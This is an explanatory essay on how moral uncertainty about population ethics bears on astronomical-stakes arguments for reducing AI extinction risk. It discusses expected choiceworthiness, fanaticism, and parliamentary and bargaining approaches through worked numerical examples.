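# Moral uncertainty as a check on astronomical-stakes arguments about AI risk

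## How the size of the future enters the case for reducing AI risk

In an astronomical-stakes argument, an action deserves priority because it affects whether an enormous number of future people will ever live. One such argument is for reducing the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction. It depends on facts about AI and on the moral premise that it is a loss when happy people never come into existence, and that the loss grows with their number. Many moral theories reject this premise. Someone who does not know which theory is true faces moral uncertainty, and still has to decide how much to do about AI.

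The argument has four steps:

1. Advanced AI might cause human extinction.
2. Extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent every later human life.
3. Those later lives count in full, and a world with more good lives in it is better.
4. So even a small cut in the risk of extinction does more good than almost any benefit to people alive now.

### The risk and the number of lives

Estimates of the danger vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that in a 2023 survey, published in 2025, the median AI researcher put a 5% probability on future AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher estimates from two individuals.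 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he thought the chance of extinction within a decade was above 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave an estimate of about 50% with no time limit. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) estimated the probability by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people, which should be more likely than extinction. Their median was 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow.

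Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that no data support estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. The objection is fair, since there is no record of past AI extinctions from which to calculate a rate. But it weakens the astronomical argument less than one might expect. Raising the probability from 5% to 50% multiplies the expected loss by ten, whereas serious estimates of how many people the future could hold differ by a factor of more than a billion.

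The classic source for the very large numbers is *Astronomical Waste* (2003) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. He started from roughly 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He estimated that, with advanced technology, each star could power about 10^42 computing operations per second, and that simulating a human mind would take about 10^17. On those figures, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10^38 potential lives, or about 10^29 per second. His more cautious estimate leaves out simulated minds and assumes that ten billion biological humans could live around an average star. The supercluster could then hold 10^23 people at a time, and each second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

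Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If the usable future is a billion years long, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or ten million years. This reasoning leads to his best-known claim, that for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. By existential risk he meant the risk of an event that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

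That definition exposes a gap in step 2 when the threat is AI. The four steps assume that nothing of comparable worth would replace humanity, but an AI that killed every human might go on to build its own civilization, and Bostrom's larger figure already counts minds that run on computers. The value lost through human extinction then depends on whether those successors would have good lives.

The argument works even if humanity never settles distant galaxies. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, give an example in which humanity can expect to last another million years, about as long as an average mammalian species, with seven billion new people each century, or 70 trillion in total. The present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime wellbeing to reduce the probability of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. Multiplying 70 trillion people by that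 reduction gives an expected gain of 700 million lives. For a present generation of seven billion, the sacrifice equals the wellbeing of seven million lives. The expected gain is therefore a hundred times the sacrifice, even though the reduction in risk is very small.

### Which moral views make the stakes astronomical

Both calculations use the total view, which adds up wellbeing across everyone who will ever live. The size of the future matters quite differently under the main alternative views.

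| View | What makes an outcome better | Do the stakes keep growing with the number of future people? |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | A greater sum of wellbeing, so adding happy people is an improvement | Yes |
| Critical-level views | A greater sum of wellbeing after subtracting a fixed amount, the critical level, for each person | Yes, but a large future is a large loss if its people fall below the critical level |
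| Average view | Higher average wellbeing across everyone who ever lives | No |
| Person-affecting views | Making people better off; creating a new happy person is not in itself good. In the simplest version only people who already exist count | No |
| Non-aggregative views | Meeting the strongest individual claims; many small claims do not add up to outweigh a large one | No |

Greaves and Ord use two populations to illustrate the difference between adding and averaging wellbeing. Population A has 4 people with a wellbeing of 50 each, and population B has 16 people with 25 each. B is better on the total view, by 400 to 200, and A is better on the average view, by 50 to 25. With a critical level of 20, each person in A contributes 30 and each person in B only 5, so A is better by 120 to 80. With a critical level of 10, B is better by 240 to 160. A critical-level view therefore supports the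 astronomical argument only for someone who expects future lives to go well enough. Greaves and Ord think that is a reasonable expectation if humanity survives, but they accept that with mediocre lives, or a very high critical level, the view would count heavily against a large future.

On the average view, survival can still be good, because later generations raise average wellbeing over all of history if living standards keep rising or merely stay at their present level. But the average cannot exceed the wellbeing of the best-off people, so a trillionfold increase in population does not make the stakes a trillion times larger.

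On person-affecting views, extinction is still a disaster for the people it would kill. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that it would take an average of about 40 years from each of six billion lives, which he placed in "the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. With eight billion people now alive, reducing the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million of them in expectation, which is a strong reason to act even without counting future generations. Bostrom also noted that advanced technology might let some people now living survive for an extremely long time. If so, someone with a person-affecting view would have to weigh the danger of developing it too fast against the deaths that come from developing it too slowly. Bostrom returned to this trade-off in a 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence.

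Non-aggregative views are also compatible with concern about AI, since each living person has a strong claim not to be killed. But on these views, the number of future people does not create an overwhelming reason to reduce AI risk. If one person's claim to be saved from death outweighs another's claim to be spared a headache, it still does when a trillion people have headaches. Philosophers also dispute whether possible people have any claim to be brought into existence.

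The total view thus leads most directly to astronomical stakes, but Bostrom pointed out that non-utilitarians can reach the same conclusion. They might value friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, provided that these goods add up across people and do not lose value merely because they lie in the future. Only one substantial part of what matters needs to meet these conditions.

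### Credence, and why one's favourite theory is a poor guide

There are good reasons to be unsure which of these views is right. The total view leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very well-off people, there is a better, vastly larger one in which no life is more than barely worth living. Most people find this hard to believe. But impossibility theorems show that every way of avoiding it has some other unwelcome result, such as a circular ranking of populations or a preference for adding miserable people over adding happy ones. Greaves and Ord conclude that any honest inquirer must be uncertain.

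Philosophers describe this uncertainty with credences. A person's credence in a moral theory is how probable they think it is, from 0 to 1, that the theory is true. Someone might have a credence of 0.4 in the total view and 0.6 in person-affecting views. *Moral Uncertainty*, a book by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), is about what such a person should do when the theories disagree.

A natural first response to moral uncertainty is to follow whichever theory one finds most credible. Philosophers call this rule My Favourite Theory, and it fits how many people talk when they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians. Applied to AI risk, anyone whose favourite theory was a person-affecting view would ignore the trillions of people who might live in the future, while anyone who leaned towards the total view would treat them as decisive.

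The rule takes no account of how much is at stake on each theory. In an example from Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory* (2022), one option is worth 5 on theory T1 and 1 on theory T2, while the alternative is worth 4 on both. The rule requires a person with a credence of 0.6 in T1 to choose the first option, which is worth one unit more than the alternative if T1 is true but three units less if T2 is. Greaves and Ord give a more extreme example, in which credence is spread over so many theories that the favourite has only 10%. Following it can then mean choosing an option that one is 90% sure is much worse.

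Defenders of the rule can reply to the complaint about stakes that calling three units on T2 more than one unit on T1 requires a common scale, which moral theories do not usually provide. But the rule has another defect even without a common scale, because its verdict depends on how one divides up the theories. The person with 0.4 credence in the total view and 0.6 in person-affecting views might split the 0.6 into 0.35 for presentism, on which only people who exist or have existed by the time of the choice count, and 0.25 for necessitarianism, on which only people who will exist whatever one chooses count. The total view is now the favourite, so the rule favours reducing the risk, where before it favoured helping people alive today. Yet the person's moral outlook has not changed, and both person-affecting theories still give no weight to people whose existence depends on avoiding extinction.

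One repair is to count two theories as one only if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. Presentism and necessitarianism differ, for instance, over a child who will be born next year whatever anyone does, so they would count separately and the total view would win with 40%. That makes the rule definite, but hardly makes its verdict more sensible. Gustafsson does not think this objection is fatal. He replies that it assumes either a natural way of grouping theories, which the rule could adopt, or the principle of doing whatever is most likely to be right, which can lead a person through a series of choices that ends in a needless loss.

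He nevertheless gave up the rule, which he had defended in 2014, for a different reason. Suppose a person is evenly split between T1 and T2 and is about to read a paper that will shift the split to 60–40 in favour of one of them. If the paper favours T1, the person will face the choice described above. If it favours T2, they will face the same choice with the two theories' scores swapped. My Favourite Theory requires the option worth 5 or 1 both times. If T1 is true, this plan has a 60% chance of yielding 5 and a 40% chance of yielding 1, an expected value of 3.4, whereas always taking the other option yields 4. The figures are the same if T2 is true. The rule therefore commits the person to a plan that is worse in expectation on both theories, and showing this doesn't require comparing one theory's units with the other's.

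### Three different low probabilities

Critics sometimes dismiss the case for reducing AI risk by saying that it multiplies a tiny probability by a huge number. They may mean the probability of catastrophe, the probability that one's own effort prevents it, or one's credence in the moral theory that makes the number huge.

The probability of an AI catastrophe need not be tiny. The median researcher's estimate of 5% is higher than many risks that people routinely insure against. But the probability that one person's work prevents a catastrophe may be tiny even when the danger is great, just as a single vote can have a one-in-millions chance of deciding an evenly matched election. A government that regulates AI developers might change the risk by far more than one researcher or donor could.

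The expected-value calculation multiplies the number of future lives by the change in risk that an action causes. The overall level of risk limits that change, since nobody can remove more than five percentage points from a risk of 5%. Suppose that someone's career reduces the probability of extinction by one in 100 million. With 70 trillion future people, the expected gain on the total view is 700,000 lives. A person who is certain of the total view could still hesitate to stake a career on such a small chance. That hesitation is about fanaticism, the tendency to let tiny probabilities of enormous value decide what to do, rather than moral uncertainty.

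Credence in the total view is a third quantity, independent of the other two. Someone could be sure that a policy would prevent extinction and still doubt that the absence of future generations would be a loss. In Greaves and Ord's example, the reduction in risk is 1 in 100,000, and the total view begins to determine the choice once one's credence in it reaches about 1% of one's credence in the person-affecting rival. Evidence about AI bears on the size of the risk reduction but not on this credence threshold.

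Moral uncertainty may weaken the argument from astronomical stakes or let it win even at low credence, depending on how one weighs the competing moral theories. The rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness multiplies each theory's stakes by one's credence in it. A tenth of 70 trillion is still seven trillion, so under this rule the total view may settle the decision even for someone who thinks it probably false. If one instead treats the theories as parties bargaining in a parliament, the total view's influence may stay closer to its share of credence.

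## Case 1: cutting extinction risk or saving lives now

Suppose a donor can fund one of two projects. Project A, perhaps research on AI safety, would cut the risk of human extinction by one in a million. Project B would certainly save 100,000 people who would otherwise die this year. The donor has some credence in the total view and puts the rest in a person-affecting view that counts only people who already exist. In this invented case, 7 billion people are alive now and 10 trillion are still to come. Those figures are on the scale that MacAskill and colleagues use in *Moral Uncertainty*. They get a future population of that size by giving humanity a one-in-ten chance of lasting as long as a typical mammalian species, without settling other planets.

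The book's default rule is to maximize expected choiceworthiness (MEC). An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. MEC multiplies each theory's score by one's credence in the theory and adds the results, so the expected choiceworthiness (EC) of A is:

EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + …

Here C(T₁) is the credence in theory T₁, and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that theory. The option with the highest total wins. If saving one life counts as one unit on both views, the donor's scores are:

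| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting view | 7,000 | 100,000 |
| Total view | 10,007,000 | 100,000 |

The scores for B leave out any descendants of the people it saves. With a credence of p in the total view, A is worth 7,000 + 10,000,000p, while B is worth 100,000 whatever p is. A is worth more than B once p exceeds 0.93%. A donor who is 98% sure that only existing people count should fund A, because it is worth 207,000 to B's 100,000. If 10^16 people are still to come, the threshold drops to 0.00093%.

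The main argument for MEC is that expected value is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, and moral uncertainty does not seem to need a different method. In one of the book's examples, Sophie is unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which capacities make something a person. It would be strange if she had to work out which before deciding whether to eat one.

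### Greaves and Ord's general result

A moral theory swamps its rivals when its far larger stakes settle a decision even though credence in it is low. Greaves and Ord proved that the total view swamps most of its rivals once populations are large enough. They compared it with the average view, two person-affecting views and two "variable value" views, on which each extra person adds less value than the one before.

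One case is a choice between a safe option and a risky one that benefits the present generation but might cause extinction. On the total view, the safe option's advantage grows without limit as the possible future population grows, while on the rival views that favour the risky option, the risky option's advantage has a fixed upper limit. So given any nonzero credence in the total view, a large enough future population makes the safe option win. The same holds for settling other planets, and for adding one moderately happy person to a large population.

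The result requires each theory to give outcomes numerical values and rank all of them, without gaps or cycles. The value of an outcome can't depend on whether it is the one that actually happens. The exchange rate between theories can be anything, but it must stay the same as the population grows. The result concerns only how good outcomes are, so it leaves open whether a person may break a promise or violate a right to bring about a better outcome.

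Critical-level views are a partial exception, because their stakes also grow without limit. Greaves and Ord show that credences in several such views combine into credence in a single view with an averaged critical level. Someone with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with a critical level of 50 should act as if they had 50% credence in a critical level of 10. For large populations, that combined view swamps the others.

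In their space settlement example, present people give up 10% of their quality of life for a century so that humanity can settle 100,000 planets. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years and has a tenth of Earth's population, with lives half as good. The gain on the total view is 100 million times the loss on a person-affecting view, so a credence of about one in 100 million in the total view is enough to favour settlement. With only ten settlements lasting 1,000 years each, the ratio is still 50 to 1.

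Many people reject the total view because of the Repugnant Conclusion. MEC also leads to something close to that conclusion, even for a person who is almost certain that the total view and other critical-level views are false. Under MEC, any population of excellent lives ranks below some vast population whose lives are barely above the averaged critical level. Greaves and Ord call this the Effective Weak Repugnant Conclusion. If most of a person's credence in critical-level views is in the total view itself, the averaged level is close to zero, so the lives in the vast population are barely worth living.

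### Comparing one theory's stakes with another's

The donor's threshold for funding A depends on the table's assumption that saving a life is worth the same on both views. The assumption is natural because the views differ only over who counts besides existing people, but the scores can't establish it, since a theory's scores fix only the relative sizes of differences within that theory. Multiplying all the person-affecting scores by 1,000 would not change which option is best on that view in any choice, yet it would raise the threshold from 0.93% to about 90%.

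Shared ground does not always give a consistent exchange rate between theories either. Prioritarianism, for example, gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. One version might value a life at the square root of the years lived. Saving a 16-year-old who will live nine more years would then be worth 9 units to a utilitarian and 1 to the prioritarian (√25 − √16). Saving a 64-year-old who will live nine more years would be worth 9 units to the utilitarian and about 0.54 to the prioritarian. Matching the two theories on the first case gives an exchange rate of 9 to 1, but matching them on the second gives about 17 to 1.

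MacAskill and colleagues still think many comparisons are meaningful. They imagine a woman who stops believing that her family matters more than strangers do. She might conclude that her family matters less than she had thought, or that strangers matter as much as her family always did. The two views rank every option the same way, but more is at stake on the second. MacAskill and colleagues treat them as distinct theories on a common scale, so one chooses an exchange rate by dividing one's credence among higher-stakes and lower-stakes versions of each theory.

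The donor could therefore put some credence in a person-affecting view on which existing people matter a thousand times more. This raises the threshold, but it falls back to 0.92% if there are 10^16 future people. A different exchange rate only changes how many future people there must be before the total view determines the choice.

Rescaling the theories separately for each decision blocks swamping. Variance normalization rescales each theory's scores so that all the theories' scores have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. When there are only two options, every theory that prefers one of them gives it +1 and the other −1. A then wins only if the donor's credence in the total view is above 50%, however many people the future might hold.

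The book recommends this method, which it calls variance voting, only for theories that cannot be compared, and gives each of those theories influence in proportion to credence. It tentatively favors calculating the variance over the available options, since nobody could do so over every conceivable option, but acknowledges that the choice then depends on which other options are on the list. In the donor's case, adding a third option of doing nothing, which is worst on both views, lowers the threshold for funding A from 50% to about 49.2%. A donor with a credence of 49.5% in the total view would fund B when choosing between the two projects, but would switch to A once doing nothing was included as an option.

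Some theories rank options without specifying how much better one is than another. The book uses the Borda rule for these theories. An option's score on a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, and the rule weights each score by the credence in that theory. In the book's example, a judge faces a crowd that will riot if an apparently innocent man goes free. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks conviction first, then a retrial, then acquittal. She has 34% in one that ranks them retrial, acquittal, conviction, and 31% in one that ranks them acquittal, retrial, conviction. The Borda rule selects the retrial, which no theory ranks lower than second. With just two options, the rule also selects the one favored by theories with more total credence.

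On the book's approach, it matters why the donor doubts the total view. A person-affecting view is similar enough to the total view for their stakes to be compared, so the total view's much larger stakes outweigh it. A non-aggregative theory that only ranks the two projects would keep influence in proportion to the donor's credence in it.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects that normalizing every theory throws away real differences in stakes. He imagines someone whose credence is evenly split between Peter Singer's view that affluent people must give away much of what they have and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that teaches people to take it easy. Normalization gives bowling and cocktails as much weight as saving lives. A defender of MEC can hardly welcome that result, since ignoring the stakes was also the main complaint against My Favourite Theory.

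### From swamping to fanaticism

MacAskill and colleagues accept swamping where theories are comparable. In an example they discuss from the philosopher Brian Hedden, a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If a unit of average happiness counts the same as a unit of total happiness, MEC supports the policy unless one's credence in the total view is below about one in 12 billion, a result Hedden thinks is crazy.

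The book replies with a case from physics. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but nobody would have concluded that the end of the world must be less bad than it seemed. The book argues that we should likewise take the stakes at face value when a moral theory implies that they are very high.

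This is a good reply to anyone who wants to shrink the total view's stakes merely because they are inconvenient. But the physicists could lower the probability of Teller's hypothesis by investigating it. We have no comparable calculation for the total view, so a small credence in it could keep dominating decisions indefinitely.

The paper suggests that much of the discomfort is probably about fanaticism, which it illustrates with a case called Doug's Lie. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which lying is better by 9.99 units, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If absolutism makes the lie infinitely bad, MEC requires Doug to let the ten people die, however small his credence in absolutism.

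In practice MEC would give even less guidance, because Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong. Every real option has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, so its expected choiceworthiness is undefined. Doug can't solve this by setting his credence in such theories to zero, because then no evidence or argument could ever change his mind about them.

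The book's main reply is that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem. There might be an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers can enter, and decision theorists have no fully satisfactory way of dealing with that possibility. Whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. The book adds that absolutism may only rank options, in which case the Borda rule applies and no value is infinite. Its chapters on practical questions such as eating meat and abortion assume that nobody has a tiny credence in a theory with enormous stakes, so they can't show that MEC copes with astronomical numbers.

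How much of this applies to the choice between A and B depends on the donor's credences. Greaves and Ord contrast home insurance, which is sensible even though fires are rare, with Pascal's Mugging. In Bostrom's story, an unarmed mugger promises any amount of value in return for a wallet, and a big enough promise makes handing it over best in expectation, however little one believes him. They think extinction risk is more like insurance, because an honest inquirer's credence in the total view and its critical-level relatives should probably be at least 1%. At exactly 1% credence in the total view, the donor should fund A by 107,000 to 100,000. The Effective Weak Repugnant Conclusion is more like the mugging, since it follows from any credence above zero.

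But MEC ranks options only by the product of credence, change in risk and number of lives. With 10^16 future people, a donor with 10% credence in the total view should value a one-in-ten-billion cut in extinction risk as highly as saving 100,000 people for certain. So a donor whose credence is reasonable can still be fanatical if the effect on the risk is tiny.

### Borrowing a solution from decision theory

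Baker doubts that MEC can borrow whatever solution works for uncertainty about facts. One popular proposal is to cap value. If the future could be worth at most 100 billion lives, a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk would add at most 100,000 to A's score, and the donor would need over 93% credence in this capped view to prefer A. But the original, uncapped total view remains an option alongside the capped one, and a donor with 1% credence in it should still fund A.

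The cap in the donor's case has its effect because it applies to humanity's future alone. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that a view that caps the value of the whole universe is still nearly linear in practice. If the universe already contains a great deal of value, everything humanity could add would move the total only a short way along the curve, and a short piece of a smooth curve is almost straight.

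Another proposal leaves the theories unchanged and applies the ceiling afterwards, as a form of risk aversion. Baker considers a moderate theory with 99.999% credence, on which option A is worth 10 and option B is worth 5, and a fanatical theory with 0.001% credence, on which A is worth 5 and B is worth a million. MEC picks B, by about 15 to 10. If a curve that levels off at 100 is applied to the scores before averaging, A wins by about 10 to 5.

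The same curve gives poor results when both theories have high stakes. Suppose that 100,000 units are at stake on a theory with 49% credence and 10,000 on a rival with 51%. The curve reduces both figures to about 100, so the rival prevails on its slightly higher credence, despite having a tenth of the stakes. A person may also be unsure whether to use the curve at all. Far more is at stake if uncapped MEC is the right rule, so the original problem of high stakes outweighing low credence could recur in the choice between rules.

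Baker also considers ignoring whatever one knows to be false. That may work against the mugger, since people plausibly know he is lying, but not against the total view, which nobody knows to be false. His objections leave no easy fix for MEC, although he allows that there may be one correct decision theory that people should follow even if they are unsure of it.

### What it costs to reject fanaticism, and to accept it

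Every way of avoiding fanaticism has a drawback, even when only facts are uncertain. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show this in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2023) with a series of trades. Someone holds a ticket for an extra year of happy life. Each trade makes the prize ten times longer and reduces the chance of winning by a tenth of one percent. Every trade looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the chance of winning is below one in 10^21. To avoid this outcome, the person must either turn down a vastly better prize at some point because of a tiny extra risk, or hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is worse than the first.

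Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) describes further problems with rejecting fanaticism. People who reject it may have to let their choices depend on remote events they cannot affect. For example, if the value of all history has an upper limit, the case for project A could depend on how many people lived happily in the ancient world. They may also have to rank options in a way they know they would reverse if they learned more. Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is easier to believe than these alternatives.

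Accepting it would change far more than the donor's choice between A and B. Baker points out that research into the highest-stakes moral theories would become a top priority, and that this research would move beyond philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism. Anyone who found a theory with infinite stakes would have to live by it. AI risk would lose its priority, as project B did, because 10^16 future lives are still finite.

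## Case 2: a charitable budget and a question about killing

MEC puts no limit on how much influence a theory can gain from high stakes. Bostrom's blog post *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009) sketches a model, based on work with Toby Ord, that does limit this influence. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates for a person-affecting view, for instance, might form one caucus. The delegates bargain and then vote, and one should do whatever the parliament decides.

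If the majority ruled, the delegates of a theory with 51% credence would win every vote and have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore imagines that the delegates believe the vote is a lottery, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. This gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions. In fact the parliament always takes the option with the most votes, so nobody has to act on the result of a lottery.

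His example is a person with 10% credence in total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize total wellbeing, and 90% in moral egoism, the view that they should look after themselves. The egoist delegates get their way on most issues. But the utilitarian delegates care far more about some issues than others, and they can win those by giving up influence on the rest. The person might donate part of their income to research on existential risk and otherwise live selfishly.

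Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give a fuller account and call the voting rule proportional chances voting. Before the vote, delegates can trade support on one motion for support on another or propose new options. In one example, Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a theory on which only human welfare matters, which favours the pie. She has 30% in one that also counts vertebrates, which favours the clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, which favours the curry, and 20% in a view that forbids eating pork. Under My Favourite Theory she would choose the pie, while the linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, because no delegate objects to it strongly.

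A theory's number of delegates depends only on its credence, so it gets no extra seats for implying that every decision is momentous. This makes the parliament resistant to fanaticism, but the parliament's choices can also be circular. Suppose three equally credible theories rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord think any method that avoids fanaticism will almost inevitably have some defect of this kind, for the same reason that the series of lottery tickets in Case 1 had no comfortable stopping point.

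### Jenny's two choices

What a parliament would decide depends on how its delegates bargain. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) replaces voting with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula from economics. In the paper's main test case, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reducing extinction risk or to helping homeless people.

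Jenny divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. On total utilitarianism, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, but where the money goes matters much more. On the common-sense theory, giving to the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk, but killing is much worse than letting die.

| Option | Total utilitarianism | Common sense | Nash product at equal credence |
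|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction risk | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Let two die, fund extinction risk | 9 | 9 | 19 |
| Kill one, fund the homeless | −9 | −9 | 1 |
| Let two die, fund the homeless | −10 | 10 | 0 |

The last column measures how much each theory gains over the disagreement point, the outcome that the bargainers would face without a deal. For an option a, the Nash product is:

N(a) = (u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂

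Here u₁(a) is the option's score on the first theory, d₁ is the disagreement point's score on that theory, and p₁ is one's credence in the theory. The solution is the option, or the lottery over options, with the highest product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set the disagreement point at (−10, −10), the worst score on each theory. Letting two die and funding extinction risk then scores 19 units above the disagreement point on both theories, so its product is √19 × √19 = 19. The top-scoring option on each theory has a product of zero, because it scores no better than the disagreement point on the other theory.

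Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use equal credences to keep the numbers simple, but the formula also covers someone who thinks total utilitarianism is probably false. Suppose Jenny can split the budget, and both theories' scores change in proportion to the money she moves. If she lets the two die and gives a share s of the budget to extinction risk, the gain is 19s on total utilitarianism and 20 − s on common sense. With credence p in total utilitarianism, the Nash product is highest at s = 20p. At 1% credence, extinction risk gets 20% of the budget and Jenny kills nobody. From 5% to 95%, it gets the whole budget and she still kills nobody. Above 95%, the solution is a lottery, and at 99% Jenny funds extinction risk and has an 80% chance of having to kill.

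Multiplying all the total-utilitarian scores by a thousand, or by 10^16, doesn't change how the options rank by Nash product, because it raises every option's product by the same factor. Such multipliers can change the result under MEC. With 1% credence in total utilitarianism and the original scores, Jenny should, under MEC, let the two die and give everything to the homeless. With a multiplier above about 5.2, she should give the whole budget to reducing extinction risk instead, and with one above 1,881, she should also kill.

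| Credence in total utilitarianism | Nash bargaining | MEC with variance normalization | MEC with total-utilitarian scores × 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% to extinction risk, no killing | Nothing to extinction risk, no killing | Everything to extinction risk, killing |
| 50% | Everything to extinction risk, no killing | Everything to extinction risk, no killing | Everything to extinction risk, killing |
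| 99% | Everything to extinction risk, 80% chance of killing | Everything to extinction risk, killing | Everything to extinction risk, killing |

Unlike a larger multiplier, a larger future makes reducing extinction risk more valuable on total utilitarianism without strengthening the case for killing one person to save two. With no multiplier, MEC gives the budget to reducing extinction risk if there are enough future people, but it does not recommend killing however many there are. Under bargaining, extra future people do not change the 20%.

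Variance normalization also removes the effect of the multiplier, and over these four options it agrees with bargaining whenever the credence in total utilitarianism is between 5% and 95%. So a person can keep MEC and still stop astronomical numbers from deciding everything. The published version of the bargaining paper (2024) makes the similar point that bargaining and a form of MEC that rescales the theories both do much of what supporters of bargaining hoped it would do.

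### What happens if the bargaining fails

Total utilitarianism gets 20% of the budget at 1% credence because its delegates have something to trade. They lose one unit by giving up the killing, while the common-sense delegates would lose 19 if it went ahead. The disagreement point is as bad for common sense as the killing, so the common-sense delegates will concede a good deal to avoid it.

This can bring fanaticism back. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that for the option favoured by a low-credence theory to win outright, the odds on that theory must exceed the product of two ratios. The first is what the high-credence theory loses if that option replaces its own favourite, divided by what it still gains over disagreement. The second is what the low-credence theory gains over disagreement, divided by what it gains over the rival's favourite option. For Jenny's budget, with the killing already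 ruled out, the ratios are 1/19 and 19/19, so the odds must be better than 1 to 19, which is the 5% threshold again.

Now suppose that on the common-sense theory, avoiding the killing matters a million times as much as where the money goes. The threshold falls to about one in a million, so even a tiny credence in total utilitarianism determines where the whole budget goes. This happens because the common-sense theory gives so much weight to avoiding the killing. A person who is almost sure that killing is a terrible wrong should not have to give more to AI safety for that reason.

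This looks rather like blackmail. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion of Bostrom's proposal, suggests forbidding blackmail among the delegates, but it doesn't fully specify that rule or give one for who sets the agenda.

A different disagreement point would weaken the threat. One alternative is the "random dictator", a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding everything equals one's credence in it. With 1% credence in the theory that favours extinction risk, common sense would still have a 99% chance of deciding if bargaining broke down, so a breakdown would be much less bad by its standards. Extinction risk then gets only about 1.2% of Jenny's budget. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider using whatever would happen if the person did nothing as the disagreement point.

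The 1.2% and the 20% come from the same theories, scores and credences. In a real negotiation there is usually a fact about what would happen without a deal, but moral theories do not really negotiate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing whichever disagreement point makes the method give satisfactory answers. That leaves open how much a donor should give to AI safety.

### One decision or two

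Jenny's compromise also depends on treating her two decisions as one. When there are two options and disagreement gives the worst score on each theory, the Nash solution is a lottery weighted by credence. If Jenny has equal credences and makes the decisions separately, she should therefore flip one coin to decide whether to kill and another to decide who gets the money. Her expected score is then 0 on both theories, compared with 9 on both if she makes the decisions jointly.

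At 1% credence, separate bargaining produces a 1% chance of killing and gives 1% of the money to extinction risk. The joint deal removes the killing and gives extinction risk 20%. According to common sense, the two results are equally good, but under total utilitarianism the gain over disagreement is 19 times larger with the joint deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. In principle, Jenny should bargain once over every choice she will ever make, but nobody can do that, and any smaller bundle of choices seems arbitrary. MEC with a fixed exchange rate avoids the problem when the choices are independent, because scoring each choice and adding the scores gives the same answer as scoring them together. Variance normalization does not if one rescales the theories separately for each choice.

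Newberry and Ord accept that this is a dilemma. A parliament that meets for every small decision can miss trades that all its delegates would welcome, while one that plans a whole life is too complicated to consult. They recommend using common sense to decide when to convene the parliament.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, offer a more definite rule. A person's options are the plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should treat them as a single choice, and the compromise wins. The rule does not require people to decide on a complete plan for the rest of their lives, because hardly anyone can.

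This gives the right answer for Jenny, but it makes a donation depend on what else the donor is deciding. If Jenny had only the money to allocate, extinction risk would get 1% of it at 1% credence. It gets 20% because she also faces a choice about killing. Someone better at planning ahead would have more choices to bundle, so they might owe a different amount to AI safety than a less organized person with the same moral views.

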